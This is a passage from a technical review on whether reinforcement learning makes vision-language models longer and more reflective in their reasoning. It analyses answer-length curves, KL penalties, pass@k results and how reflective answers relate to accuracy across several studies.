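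The choice of training questions also affected answer length in MM-Eureka. In the first version, answers got shorter when Meng and colleagues did not filter the questions by difficulty. In the April version, they tested a filter that drops questions during training if the model's sampled answers are all right or all wrong, because such questions yield zero advantage. Reward and length both rose steadily with the filter. Without it, accuracy improved at first, then fell almost to zero, and answers became much shorter. This shortening was part of a breakdown in training, whereas answers in R1-V got shorter as the model improved.

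These results may explain why the two March reports conflict. Answers grew longer when Meng and colleagues trained an instruct model without a KL penalty, but shrank when Zhou and colleagues trained one with a KL coefficient of 0.04. MM-Eureka's answers also shrank at a quarter of that value, while DeepSeek's coefficient was only 0.001. The penalty, rather than the use of an instruct model, might therefore have prevented growth in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. This is an inference, because neither team ran the other's setup.

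The KL penalty may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Zhou and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.04 for their base model too, and its answers grew. The instruct model's answers fell sharply early in training, so it moved away from its starting point quickly despite the penalty. Coefficients from different codebases are also hard to compare, since the same number has a different effect depending on how the code applies the penalty and scales the rewards.

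### Seeds, models and datasets

Ma and colleagues ran each of their training settings three times, while most reports of a visual aha moment show only one run per setting. They trained the 7B instruct models of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL on two datasets, mm_math5k, where the problem text contains most of the information, and geometry3k, where the model has to get it from the diagram. They used Reinforce++, an algorithm related to GRPO, with a loss that also divides by length. They gave no reward for format and trained only the language model, keeping the image encoder and connector fixed.

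Answer length depended on the model, the dataset and the random seed, which controls chance elements of a run such as the sampling of answers. The three runs of the same setting differed more in answer length late in training. Part of the rise in a single curve may therefore be due to chance, and the curve is least reliable in the late stages, where the longest answers usually appear in reports of an aha moment.

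Accuracy on the training questions rose in all four settings, but answers did not get longer in all of them. Qwen2.5-VL's answers grew steadily on mm_math5k, while Qwen2-VL's answers got shorter on both datasets even as it improved. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the geometry3k test set went from 23.1% to an average of 31.1% over training. Qwen2.5-VL gained less on the mm_math5k test set, going from 28.0% to 31.8% as its answers grew. The mm_math5k test set has only 100 problems, so that gain amounts to about four questions.

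The model family may explain the conflicting results of Zhou and colleagues and Meng and colleagues better than the KL penalty does. Answers got shorter in R1-V, open-r1-multimodal and Zhou and colleagues' experiments with instruct models, all of which used Qwen2-VL. Ma and colleagues also saw answers shorten with Qwen2-VL, using a different algorithm and no format reward. The first MM-Eureka used InternVL2.5. This too is an inference, since no team trained both families with the same settings.

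Qwen2.5-VL doesn't always write more after training. *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (Xiao, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to it and found that accuracy clearly improved without longer reasoning. The paper also notes that output length in other VLMs trained by reinforcement learning alone changed by only −20% to +10%. In *SSL4RL* (2025), which trains VLMs on puzzles made from images, such as jigsaws, length stayed within a range of about 50 tokens throughout training.

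### Format, caps and difficulty

Early changes in length often come from the model learning what an acceptable answer looks like. VisualThinker's answers got shorter at first because training suppressed the HTML code, and the 38B model in the first MM-Eureka had a similar dip while it learned the format. Growth measured from the bottom of such a dip is partly recovery. *GeometryZero* (2025) reports that answer length rose, fell and rose again in 7B models trained on geometry problems. With plain GRPO, the 1.5B model never had the final rise, which the paper attributes to the model's limited capacity.

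Training can also teach a model to skip the reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a text model trained on a single question, with rewards that favored bare final answers. Its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps, mostly in the first 20. Accuracy then fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on one set of competition problems. On tasks that need few written steps, the same shortcut may not reduce accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' instruct model, with its stock sentence about measuring distances, seems to be an example.

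Training treats an answer as wrong if it reaches the length cap before giving a result, because the checking program finds nothing to mark as correct. A low cap therefore penalizes long reasoning even when the reasoning is sound, and a higher cap removes that pressure. The cap was 700 tokens for VisualThinker, 2,048 for Ma and colleagues and 4,096 for the VLM runs of Liu, Yin and colleagues, so the length curves from these projects had very different upper limits. Liu, Yin and colleagues also applied a penalty that rose to 0.3 points over the last 512 tokens before the cap. An answer of 3,840 tokens lost 0.15 points, whether or not it was right.

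The difficulty of the training questions also has a large effect on answer length. Xiao and colleagues sorted the questions in Geometry3K by how often Qwen2.5-VL got them right in eight attempts. They then trained one model only on the hard questions (at most a quarter of attempts right) and another only on the easy ones (at least three-quarters right). Training on hard questions made answers much longer but barely improved accuracy, while training on easy questions made answers shorter and improved accuracy.

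Xiao and colleagues attribute the greater growth on hard questions to the division by length, because hard questions produce more wrong answers and the loss favors long wrong answers over short ones. The number of wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, because each wrong answer's advantage is closer to zero when there are more of them. A simpler possibility is that hard problems take more steps to write out. Before any training, Qwen2.5-VL already used an average of 318 tokens on easy test questions and 412 on hard ones. Under either explanation, training on harder questions will probably make answers grow more, whether or not the model gets much better at answering them.

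Answers can also get longer in training that isn't mainly about reasoning. *Perception Before Reasoning* (2025) trains a VLM in two stages, the first aimed at perception. In that stage, answers got longer at a nearly constant rate until the researchers added a length penalty. They added it because very long outputs can reduce performance and destabilize the second stage.

### Growth as a learned use of extra steps

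There is still a good case that some growth reflects better reasoning. If longer answers to a question are right more often because they contain steps the short ones leave out, GRPO will reinforce those steps, and average length will rise as the model learns to use them. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment, answers grew alongside the reward even with the corrected loss, so dividing by length can't be the only cause of growth.

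Some length also seems to help VLMs. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) sorts each model's answers into five groups by length. When the models got all the evidence at once, accuracy rose from 55.8% in the shortest group to 58.9% in the middle group, then fell to 40.8% in the longest. The paper concludes that in this setting "some length is reasoning and it pays". But the groups contain different questions, and models tend to answer hard questions at greater length and less accurately. Extra steps could therefore help more than these figures suggest, or the peak could come from the mix of questions.

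Comparing many answers to the same question avoids this problem. *Re²* (2026) does this for text models, with 128 answers per problem. The longer answers usually followed an early mistake, such as a wrong approach, and the model rarely recovered however much more it wrote. In those cases, the extra length was a result of the mistake. Making the same comparison at several points in training would show whether a model was learning to use length better.

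The two explanations predict different patterns:

| Measurement | If the loss is driving growth | If useful steps are driving growth |
|---|---|---|
| Length of right and wrong answers | Mostly the wrong ones grow | Right ones grow too, above all on newly solved questions |
| Length after the reward levels off | Keeps growing | Levels off as well |
| Several answers to one question | Longer ones are no more likely to be right | Longer ones are right more often, up to a point |
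| Training without the length term | Most of the growth disappears | Growth and the gain in accuracy both remain |

Both explanations predict that answers will grow more on hard questions, so finding this would not distinguish between them. The main evidence in the first reports is a curve of average length rising with accuracy, which would not distinguish between them either, because it averages over right and wrong answers and over easy and hard questions.

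For text models, Liu, Chen and colleagues' results fit both columns. Useful steps could explain the growth while the reward was rising, and the loss could explain much of the growth after the reward levelled off. In VLMs, the LUSPO runs come closest to the test in the last row. Without the length term, answers stayed long and average accuracy was slightly higher, which favors the useful-steps explanation. But Liu, Yin and colleagues compared only average lengths, so the extra tokens could be in the right answers, where they might have helped, or in the wrong ones.

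## Does reinforcement learning create reflection or amplify it?

Reflection counts as an aha moment only if it first appears during reinforcement learning. The examples in the first reports came from models already in training, so finding out whether reflection was there before requires examining the models' outputs from before reinforcement learning began.

### Reflection at "epoch 0"

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who later proposed Dr. GRPO, did this for text models in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, within weeks of DeepSeek's report. They gave 500 problems from MATH, a standard mathematics benchmark, to base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama 3 families. For each problem, they sampled eight answers at each of ten temperatures, which control how random the choice of each token is, for a total of 40,000 answers per model.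 They then searched the answers for phrases that suggest reflection, using a list checked by people. They left out "wait" because it doesn't always signal reflection.

Models from every family except Llama produced such phrases at "epoch 0", before any reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B produced none. Qwen models wrote "recheck" and "rethink", for example, while DeepSeek-Math wrote "let's think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data explains the difference in wording. Qwen2.5 models, the starting point for most open replications of R1-Zero, reflected the most.

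This doesn't quite contradict DeepSeek. Its *Nature* article identifies the aha moment by the word "wait", which Liu and colleagues excluded. The sudden rise of "wait" in R1-Zero could be a real change in how that model wrote. But in their later paper on R1-Zero-like training, Liu and colleagues also found reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started.

Much of the early reflection did not lead to a better solution. Liu and colleagues call such reflection superficial. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they found that some reflections confirmed a right answer or corrected a wrong one, while others introduced an error into a right answer or repeated without reaching an answer. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases appeared in wrong answers at every temperature. This count probably makes reflection look worse than it is, because a small base model gets many problems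 wrong whether or not it reflects, and an answer stuck in a loop can contain the same phrase dozens of times.

### The same phrases in untrained vision-language models

*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) extends the search to VLMs. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each MathVision question and looked for keywords such as "re-evaluate" and "re-check". They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two models that other teams had trained from it with GRPO:

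| Model | Reported frequency of reflection |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before reinforcement learning | 6.07 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6.59 |
| MM-Eureka | 11.98 |

The paper gives no unit for these numbers. They are most likely percentages of answers, since the chart's caption refers to the frequency of responses with and without an aha moment. They could also be average counts out of the 16 samples, in which case the untrained model reflected in more than a third of its answers. Either way, the model already reflected before training. Reflection became about twice as frequent in MM-Eureka and hardly changed in VLAA-Thinker. Reflective answers did not become more accurate in either model.

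If the percentages are right, GRPO had many reflective answers to learn from at the first step. If 6% of answers contained reflection, spread evenly over questions, about 39% of groups of eight would include at least one reflective answer, which training could reinforce if it was correct. In a model like Llama-3.1-8B, with no reflective answers in 40,000, training would have no reflection to reinforce directly.

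The paper acknowledges that keywords are a crude measure. Two of its examples both contain "re-evaluate". In one, angles B and D of a parallelogram add up to 100°, and the correct answer for angle A is 130°. The model wrongly treats B and D as neighbouring angles that must add up to 180°, re-evaluates, decides that the question must be mistaken and answers 140°. In the other, the model's working leads to an angle of −30°, and it re-evaluates and gives the correct answer, 30°. The paper counts this as useful reflection, and it did prevent an impossible answer. But the reasoning is still wrong after the correction, because it places a right angle at the wrong vertex.

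Ma and colleagues tracked how often 15 reflective words appeared during training. Reflection was more common in Qwen2.5-VL than in the older Qwen2-VL, which they think may come from the pretraining text, but only a minority of answers contained it in either model. "Re-evaluate" and "re-examine" became steadily more frequent in Qwen2.5-VL, while "verify" spiked early in Qwen2-VL and then fluctuated. Their list includes "wait" and "yet", which often have nothing to do with reflection. Still, they conclude, in agreement with the other counts, that reinforcement learning amplifies reflection rather than creating it from scratch.

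### Open Vision Reasoner

In *Open Vision Reasoner*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the best case that a VLM acquires something new. They fine-tuned the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 2 million text-only answers written by DeepSeek-R1, then ran 900 steps of reinforcement learning on about 300,000 problems, some with images and some without. During reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from about 7,000 tokens to more than 12,000, rising sharply each time they raised the length cap. The final model scored 51.8% on MathVision, against 25.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

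To see where the visual behaviour came from, they had GPT-4o read the model's reasoning on a small version of MathVision and count four behaviours, each in a textual and a visual form. Backtracking, for example, means giving up an approach that isn't working. Its visual form is visual reflection, in which the model goes back to the image after a suspected mistake ("Let me see the image again"). Verification means checking a result, and visual verification means checking it against the image. Wei and colleagues then calculated

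$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{rate of the visual behaviour}}{\text{rate of its textual counterpart}}$$

The transfer rate for backtracking rose from 2.5% to 17.3% over the stages of training, ending at about one visual reflection for every six cases of textual backtracking. Backtracking also became more frequent, so visual reflection must have increased at least about sevenfold. The transfer rate for verification stayed near zero throughout.

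Visual reflection was already common at the beginning of the cold start, which is surprising because the cold start contained no images. Wei and colleagues attribute this to what they call mental imagery. DeepSeek-R1 often writes "let me visualize" or "let me see the image" when solving text-only problems. The VLM learned these phrases from DeepSeek-R1 and kept using them when given images, so its visual reflection isn't an aha moment in the original sense.

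During reinforcement learning, visual reflection first became less frequent, then rose above all earlier levels. Wei and colleagues interpret this as selection, in which the model memorizes many behaviours during the cold start and reinforcement learning then selects and scales up the effective ones. This is plausible, but they measured how often the behaviours occurred, not whether the behaviours helped. Longer answers may also account for part of the increase.

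Verification doesn't fit the selection explanation well either. Checking a result against the image seems at least as useful as looking again after a mistake, yet it hardly transferred. Wei and colleagues suggest that R1's text contains no precursor of verification, or that backtracking is more fundamental to visual reasoning, but they leave both suggestions for later work. If the first is right, the model's final behaviours depended more on the cold-start examples than on how useful each behaviour was.

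### What the trained model can solve

A count of phrases can't show whether training has extended what a model can do. For this, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a $p$ = 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, the problem will usually look unsolvable after one try, but the model has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries.

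Imagine a test with two problems. Before training, the model solves the first 60% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score, pass@1, rises from 31% to 47.5%, but its pass@128 falls from about 96% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many text models. The trained models led at small $k$, but their base models caught up and overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. The base models could already reflect. When the researchers searched 2,048 samples per problem for correct base-model solutions to the hardest AIME questions, the ones they selected tended to be long and reflective.

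They ran the same test on one VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they trained with GRPO on Geometry3K. They evaluated it on MathVista and MathVision after removing the multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. Again, the original model solved more problems than the trained one at large $k$. To check that the solutions were real, they read the reasoning on problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. For both the original and the trained model, seven of eight such problems had at least one correct chain of reasoning.

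This is good evidence that the training mostly made existing solutions easier to sample, but it comes from one VLM and a fairly small set of geometry problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the result. The dispute continues for text models, where *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view.

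The results of Ma and colleagues on geometry3k, a version of the same dataset, are more mixed:

| Model and question set | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@8 before | pass@8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, validation | 31.3 | 33.4 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, test | 38.6 | 41.5 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, validation | 18.3 | 25.2 | 41.7 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, test | 20.3 | 30.3 | 46.6 | 58.0 |

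The "after" figures are averages over all epochs and three runs, with a temperature of 0.6 for pass@1 and 1.0 for pass@8. Qwen2.5-VL improved slightly at pass@1 but not at pass@8, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The drop on the validation set is small, at about seven questions out of 300, and the model reached 64.4 at its best epoch.

Qwen2-VL improved by more than 10 points when given eight tries per problem (pass@8). Eight tries are too few to tell whether this reflects new ability. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 5% to 10%, pass@8 for that problem rises from 34% to 57%, even though the model could already solve it. The more important result here is that Qwen2-VL, the less reflective of the two models, gained more while its answers got shorter, so training didn't add written reflection in this case.

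The same limit applies to the finding by Meng and colleagues that the number of problems with no correct answer in eight tries hardly changed in the 32B MM-Eureka. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time still has an 85% chance of failing all eight tries. Their test was also multiple-choice. With four options, blind guessing gives at least one right answer in eight tries about 90% of the time, so a problem with none is more likely to be one on which the model keeps making the same mistake. It is useful to know that such mistakes persist, but the count is a poor measure of the limits of a model's ability.

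### A visual skill that did improve

Reinforcement learning can also improve how a VLM uses an image, if the task requires it. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first show that ordinary training requires little use of the image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K with every training image replaced by a plain gray canvas, then tested it with the real images. The 3B model still made about half of the gain it made with real training images, and the 7B model nearly four-fifths. Learning to write answers the checker could read doesn't explain this, since the share was about the same on questions for which the untrained 3B model already did so.

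They then built a task that can't be solved without looking at the image. The model sees a plot of labelled points and has to answer a question such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The question doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it first. After 100 steps of standard GRPO on plots with 8 and 12 points, the 7B model's accuracy on 20-point plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on gray canvases for 30 steps improved accuracy by almost nothing, while 30 steps with real images raised it to 74%.

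The image encoder and the connector stayed frozen, so a given plot produced the same visual tokens before and after training. The language model learned to use them better. The untrained model already succeeded more than 40% of the time, though Ye and colleagues had chosen a task at which it would sometimes succeed, as GRPO requires. They say it remains open whether such training develops abilities or makes existing ones easier to elicit.

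### Why an old habit can still be useful

Creating and amplifying differ partly in degree. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so "already present" has to mean that the text appears in a realistic number of samples. Most users also take one answer from a model, not 256. If training raises a good habit from 6% of answers to 12%, or shifts it from the wrong moments to the right ones, users benefit even if the original model could have done the same with enough tries.

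Liu and colleagues trained a text-only base model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The base model already tried a combination, rejected it and tried another, which is a sensible way to play, but it mostly failed. The reward was 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a correct one. Until about step 88, the model mainly learned to finish in time and format its answer, and long wrong answers became rarer. After that it retried more often, its correct answers grew longer, and the reward kept rising.

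Liu and colleagues conclude that training turned superficial reflection into effective reflection. They did not block the retries to see whether the reward would fall, but in this game it is hard to see how else the model would find most solutions. The same stage of training also produced more unsuccessful retries, which accounted for part of the growth in output length.

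## Are longer and more reflective answers right more often?

Reflection can become more common during training without improving accuracy. To test whether it helps, researchers have sorted several VLMs' answers into those with reflection and those without, and compared how often each kind is right. Others have compared long answers with short ones. The results conflict, partly because researchers count reflection differently and partly because models tend to write and reflect more on questions that are hard for them.

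### Two ways to count reflection

Ma and colleagues count an answer as reflective if it contains at least one of 15 words and phrases. Nine are forms of "recheck", "re-evaluate", "re-examine" and "rethink", and the other six are "check again", "think again", "try again", "verify", "wait" and "yet". They then calculate five ratios for each batch of training answers. In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of answers, $R$ the number that are reflective, $C$ the number that are correct and $B$ the number that are both.

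| Ratio | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share of all answers with reflection | $R/N$ |
| Share of correct answers with reflection | $B/C$ |
| Share of wrong answers with reflection | $(R-B)/(N-C)$ |
| Accuracy of answers with reflection | $B/R$ |
| Accuracy of answers without reflection | $(C-B)/(N-R)$ |

The two accuracies at the bottom of the table are conditional accuracies, and comparing them shows whether reflective answers are right more often.

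Counting reflective words from a list is easy, and anyone can repeat the count. But the count wrongly includes "verify" in "verify that the triangles are similar" and "yet" in "we don't know the angle yet". It also misses "upon closer inspection", the phrase Meng and colleagues singled out in MM-Eureka, and any correction the model makes in words that aren't on the list.

It also treats very different kinds of reflection alike, as two examples from Ma and colleagues show. In one, the model wrongly assumes that two sides of a right triangle are equal and reaches the contradiction 144 = 9. It writes that it needs to "re-evaluate the problem", switches to the correct theorem about the altitude and gets the right length, 13.4. In the other, the model squares $5\sqrt{26}$ and gets 250 instead of 650, so the given lengths no longer seem to form a right triangle. It suggests that the lengths may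 be wrong and says it will "re-examine" them, but then calculates the sine correctly from those same lengths without finding its arithmetic error. Both answers count as reflective and correct, but the model abandoned the faulty step only in the first.

The alternative is to have another language model read the answers, which can recognize a correction in any wording and ignore a "yet" that doesn't signal one. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked an OpenAI model whether each answer contained backtracking or verification. They identify the model as GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another.

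The wording of their prompt creates a different problem. It tells the judge to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors", and to look for others such as creative analogies, which aren't reflection. The judge sees only the model's reasoning, without the question, the image or the correct answer, so it has little basis for deciding whether a step was beneficial. It may favor text that reads like successful work. In that case it would flag right answers more often than equally reflective wrong ones, which would make reflection look more accurate than it is. A word list probably makes reflection look less accurate than it is, because it also counts the empty phrases of a model stuck in a loop.

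d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, combine the two methods for text models. They first search for cue phrases, then ask GPT-4o whether the model really changed its approach and, as a separate question, whether the change helped. When the judge's output is unclear, they record no change. On mathematics problems, the judge's agreement with the majority view of human readers was 0.79 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This method still misses corrections without a cue phrase, but it doesn't build the benefit into the definition. Wu and colleagues give no comparable check of their judge.

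### What happened to reflective answers during training

In all four combinations of model and dataset that Ma and colleagues tested, the share of reflective answers rose and fell with answer length. Some of this is automatic, because a longer answer has more chances to include a word from the list used to identify reflection. If every 100 tokens have a 1% chance of containing such a word, about 3% of 300-token answers and 6% of 600-token answers will count as reflective, even though the model uses the words equally often per token. Reflection also adds tokens, so it can cause the length as well as result from it.

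Neither length nor reflection tracked accuracy reliably. Qwen2-VL improved on both datasets while its answers got shorter. When Qwen2.5-VL trained on mm_math5k, reflection became more common, but the accuracy of reflective answers stayed between 20% and 30%. The model's overall accuracy on that dataset's validation questions averaged about 40% during training. The two accuracy figures come from different sampling settings, but reflective answers were probably right less often than the rest.

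Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracy of reflective answers and the accuracy of other answers, weighted by how common each kind is. If overall accuracy rises while reflective answers become more common but stay at the same low accuracy, the other answers must have improved. Suppose reflection spreads from 5% of answers to 15%, always with 25% accuracy, while overall accuracy rises from 36% to 45%. Then the accuracy of answers without reflection must have risen from about 37% to about 49%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from answers without reflection.

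The accuracy of reflective answers stayed flat, but a modest improvement could be hard to detect. Each batch had 896 answers. If 5% of them were reflective, the accuracy for a batch would be based on about 45 answers, and even the average of three runs would typically be off by about 4 points by chance alone. The questions on which the model reflects can also change during training, which makes early and late reflective answers hard to compare.

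### Lower accuracy on MathVision

*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* used a keyword search to find reflection in Qwen2.5-VL before reinforcement learning, and it also reports conditional accuracies from that search. The table compares these with each model's overall MathVision score from the same paper. The differences are approximate because the overall scores may come from different sampling settings.

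| Model | Accuracy of reflective answers | Overall accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before reinforcement learning | 20.17 | 24.87 | −4.70 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 18.98 | 26.61 | −7.63 |
| MM-Eureka | 18.68 | 28.36 | −9.68 |

In all three models, an answer with "re-evaluate" or a similar word was less likely to be right than the average answer. The gap was wider in the trained models. MM-Eureka was about 3.5 points more accurate overall than the model it started from, but its reflective answers were 1.5 points less accurate.

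The paper suggests that the aha moment may be "more of a mirage" than a sign of real reasoning ability. Its figures show that reflective wording is a poor sign that an answer is right, but not that the model would have done better without it, because a model may reflect mainly when a question is hard.

### How difficulty can reverse the result

Suppose a model answers 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. Reflection appears in 10 of its answers to the easy problems and 60 of its answers to the hard ones.

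| Problems | Accuracy with reflection | Accuracy without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85% of 10 answers | 80% of 90 answers |
| Hard | 25% of 60 answers | 20% of 40 answers |
| All | 34% of 70 answers | 62% of 130 answers |

Reflective answers are 5 points more accurate than unreflective ones on both the easy and the hard problems. Over all the problems together, they are 28 points less accurate, because most of them are answers to hard problems. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Difficulty is the confounder because it affects both how often the model reflects and how often it is right.

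The differences on MathVision are much smaller than 28 points, so a moderate tendency to reflect on harder questions could explain them even if reflection helped a little.

Difficulty could also explain why the accuracy of reflective answers fell after training. If the model in the example learned to solve the ten easy problems without reflecting, and nothing else changed, its reflective accuracy would drop from 34% to 25% because all its remaining reflective answers would be on hard problems. Reflection would be just as useful on those problems as before.

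The pooled figures for MathVision would look much the same whether reflection helped, did nothing or did some harm, so we can't tell from them whether it helped. The researchers had 16 answers to each question and could have compared reflective answers with other answers to the same question, but the paper reports only pooled figures.

### Higher accuracy for some models on geometry

Wu and colleagues tested five VLMs trained by reinforcement learning, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The geometry test had 754 distinct questions from GeoQA170K, a larger collection based on GeoQA. They produced answers in several ways:

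- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token and gives one answer.
- Majority voting samples several answers and keeps the most common result.
- Best-of-N also samples several answers, but the model itself then picks the one it judges best.
- Chain-of-thought decoding starts several answers from different first tokens and keeps the one whose final answer has the highest confidence score.

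For each model, the paper reports the accuracy of reflective answers under the method where it was highest. The table compares this figure with the model's overall accuracy under the same method, using four answers per question. The paper doesn't name the dataset for the reflective figures, but they are close to the GeoQA results.

| Model | Method | Reflective answers | All answers | Difference |
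|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | Chain-of-thought decoding | 28.1 | 31.0 | −2.9 |
| R1-VL-7B | Probably best-of-N with the image | 49.5 | 44.6 | +4.9 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | Chain-of-thought decoding | 48.4 | 45.1 | +3.3 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | Chain-of-thought decoding | 49.5 | 49.7 | −0.2 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | Majority voting | 65.5 | 61.9 | +3.6 |

Wu and colleagues call the method used for R1-VL-7B "VLM" without defining the term. But the model's highest overall score under any method was 44.6%, so its reflective answers were more accurate than its answers overall, whichever method they mean.

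These figures don't fit the paper's summary well. Wu and colleagues write that answers with aha moments "do not lead to higher accuracy", even with the best result for each model. But reflective answers scored higher than average in three of the five models, about the same in one and lower in one. The gap between reflective and other answers is also wider than the table shows, because the overall figure includes the reflective answers. If half of VL-Rethinker's answers were reflective, the other half must have scored about 58.3%, or 7 points lower.

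We can't tell how reliable the higher scores are, because the paper doesn't report how many answers the judge flagged. If the judge flagged half of VL-Rethinker's 754 answers, the gap of 7 points would be about twice its standard error, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. If the judge flagged a tenth, the gap would be 4 points with a standard error of nearly 6, so chance could easily explain it.

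Wu and colleagues also checked how often, when the chosen answer was wrong, one of the rejected answers was both reflective and correct. This happened in 19.5% of cases for VL-Rethinker and 2.7% for R1-VL-2B. Given the error rates in the table, that is about 56 questions for VL-Rethinker and 14 for R1-VL-2B. Correct reflective answers therefore seem to be uncommon in R1-VL-2B, and its figure of 28.1% may rest on a small sample.

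Wu and colleagues treat these recovery rates as further evidence that aha moments have little potential to fix mistakes. But the rate depends on how often the model reflects and on whether any of the rejected answers was right. A model that rarely reflects will have a low rate even if its reflection always helps.

Choosing the best of several methods also favors reflection, because with small samples one method will often score high by luck. This strengthens the negative result for R1-VL-2B, whose best accuracy on reflective answers, 28.1%, is still below its overall accuracy under every method except greedy decoding.

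Difficulty probably lowers the accuracy of reflective answers here, as it does on MathVision, so scoring above average despite it would count in favor of reflection. But there are two other possible explanations for the higher score. The judge may have favored answers that looked successful, as its prompt encouraged. Its definition of reflection also includes verification, which a model often writes after reaching a result that already looks sound, whereas backtracking usually follows a problem. Verification could therefore be associated with higher accuracy, and backtracking with lower accuracy, even if neither changed any answers.

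*First Try Matters* (2025) examines eight text-based reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and finds a strong correlation between reflection and accuracy. This can't be mainly the result of models correcting their answers, because once a model had proposed an answer, later reflection mostly confirmed it and seldom overturned it.

The table from Wu and colleagues therefore doesn't support their statement that reflective answers are no more accurate, nor can it establish that reflection helped. They attribute the supposed lack of benefit to these models being poor at verifying their own answers, an explanation that rests on separate tests.

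### Longer answers in newer vision-language models

Length is easier to measure than reflection, but difficulty confuses the comparison in the same way.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Where Things Are to What They Are For*, compared instruct and reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL. Their benchmark has 1,555 multiple-choice questions about videos of indoor scenes. The questions ask, for example, how many objects meet a condition or which remote control belongs to which device. The reasoning versions, which had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, scored slightly lower at each of three sizes:

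| Qwen3-VL size | Instruct version | Reasoning version | Length of reasoning on lost questions, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 53.3 | 51.4 | 1.22 times |
| 32B | 59.0 | 55.9 | 1.12 times |
| 235B | 60.7 | 57.9 | 1.41 times |

On the "lost" questions, which the instruct version got right and the reasoning version got wrong, the reasoning version wrote 12% to 41% more than its average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that excessive reasoning makes a model drift from the meaning of the question.

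The comparison can't show this, because the average covers all questions, including the easy ones. The lost questions are likely to be harder than average for the reasoning model, which got every one of them wrong. They aren't impossible, since the instruct model got them right, although with four options some of its right answers will be luck. A better comparison would be with the questions that only the reasoning model got right. If its answers to those were just as long, length would not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

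More reasoning isn't always a disadvantage on this benchmark either. GPT-5.4 scored 67.3%, and the version labelled "High", with more reasoning, scored 72.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that larger Qwen3-VL models wrote shorter reasoning and were more accurate. *MMR-Life* (2026), which tests 14 multimodal models on questions about several real-life images, instead reports that models with longer average outputs scored higher, with about the same gain for each doubling of length. The two findings are compatible because a comparison within one family mostly reflects size, while a comparison of 14 varied models also reflects how recent they are and how their developers trained them. Neither finding shows whether a given model would be more accurate if it wrote more.

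*Composition, Not Conversation* sorts each model's answers by length separately, so differences between models don't explain why accuracy peaks at middling lengths. But the pattern varied a good deal from model to model. With all the evidence available at once, Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy rose from 66.7% in the shortest fifth of answers to 76.4% in the middle fifth, then fell to 53.9% in the longest. Ministral-3-8B's accuracy only declined, from 52.6% to 22.9%. When the evidence arrived in pieces over several turns, average accuracy fell steadily from 49.3% to 41.0%.

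Most of these answers contain very little reasoning. When the models received a whole question in one turn, their answers averaged only 18 characters. A short answer may be "red" and a medium-length one "a red bicycle". The peak is therefore poor evidence about the long chains of reasoning that reinforcement learning can produce.

The relation between length and accuracy also depends on the type of question. In *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026), length had no clear relation to accuracy on benchmarks that mainly test perception, but wrong answers were generally longer on benchmarks that mainly test reasoning. The paper attributes this to hard problems needing more exploration, and its own model did give its longest answers to hard questions.

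*Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (2026) reports the clearest positive relation between length and accuracy. Longer chains of reasoning went with higher accuracy on questions about still images, but with lower accuracy on questions about audio. The paper suggests that the extra text helps with images because the model first describes the picture in words and then reasons from the description. This is a plausible way for length to help VLMs in particular, but the evidence is again a correlation across different questions, and questions about images with a lot to describe could also be easier.

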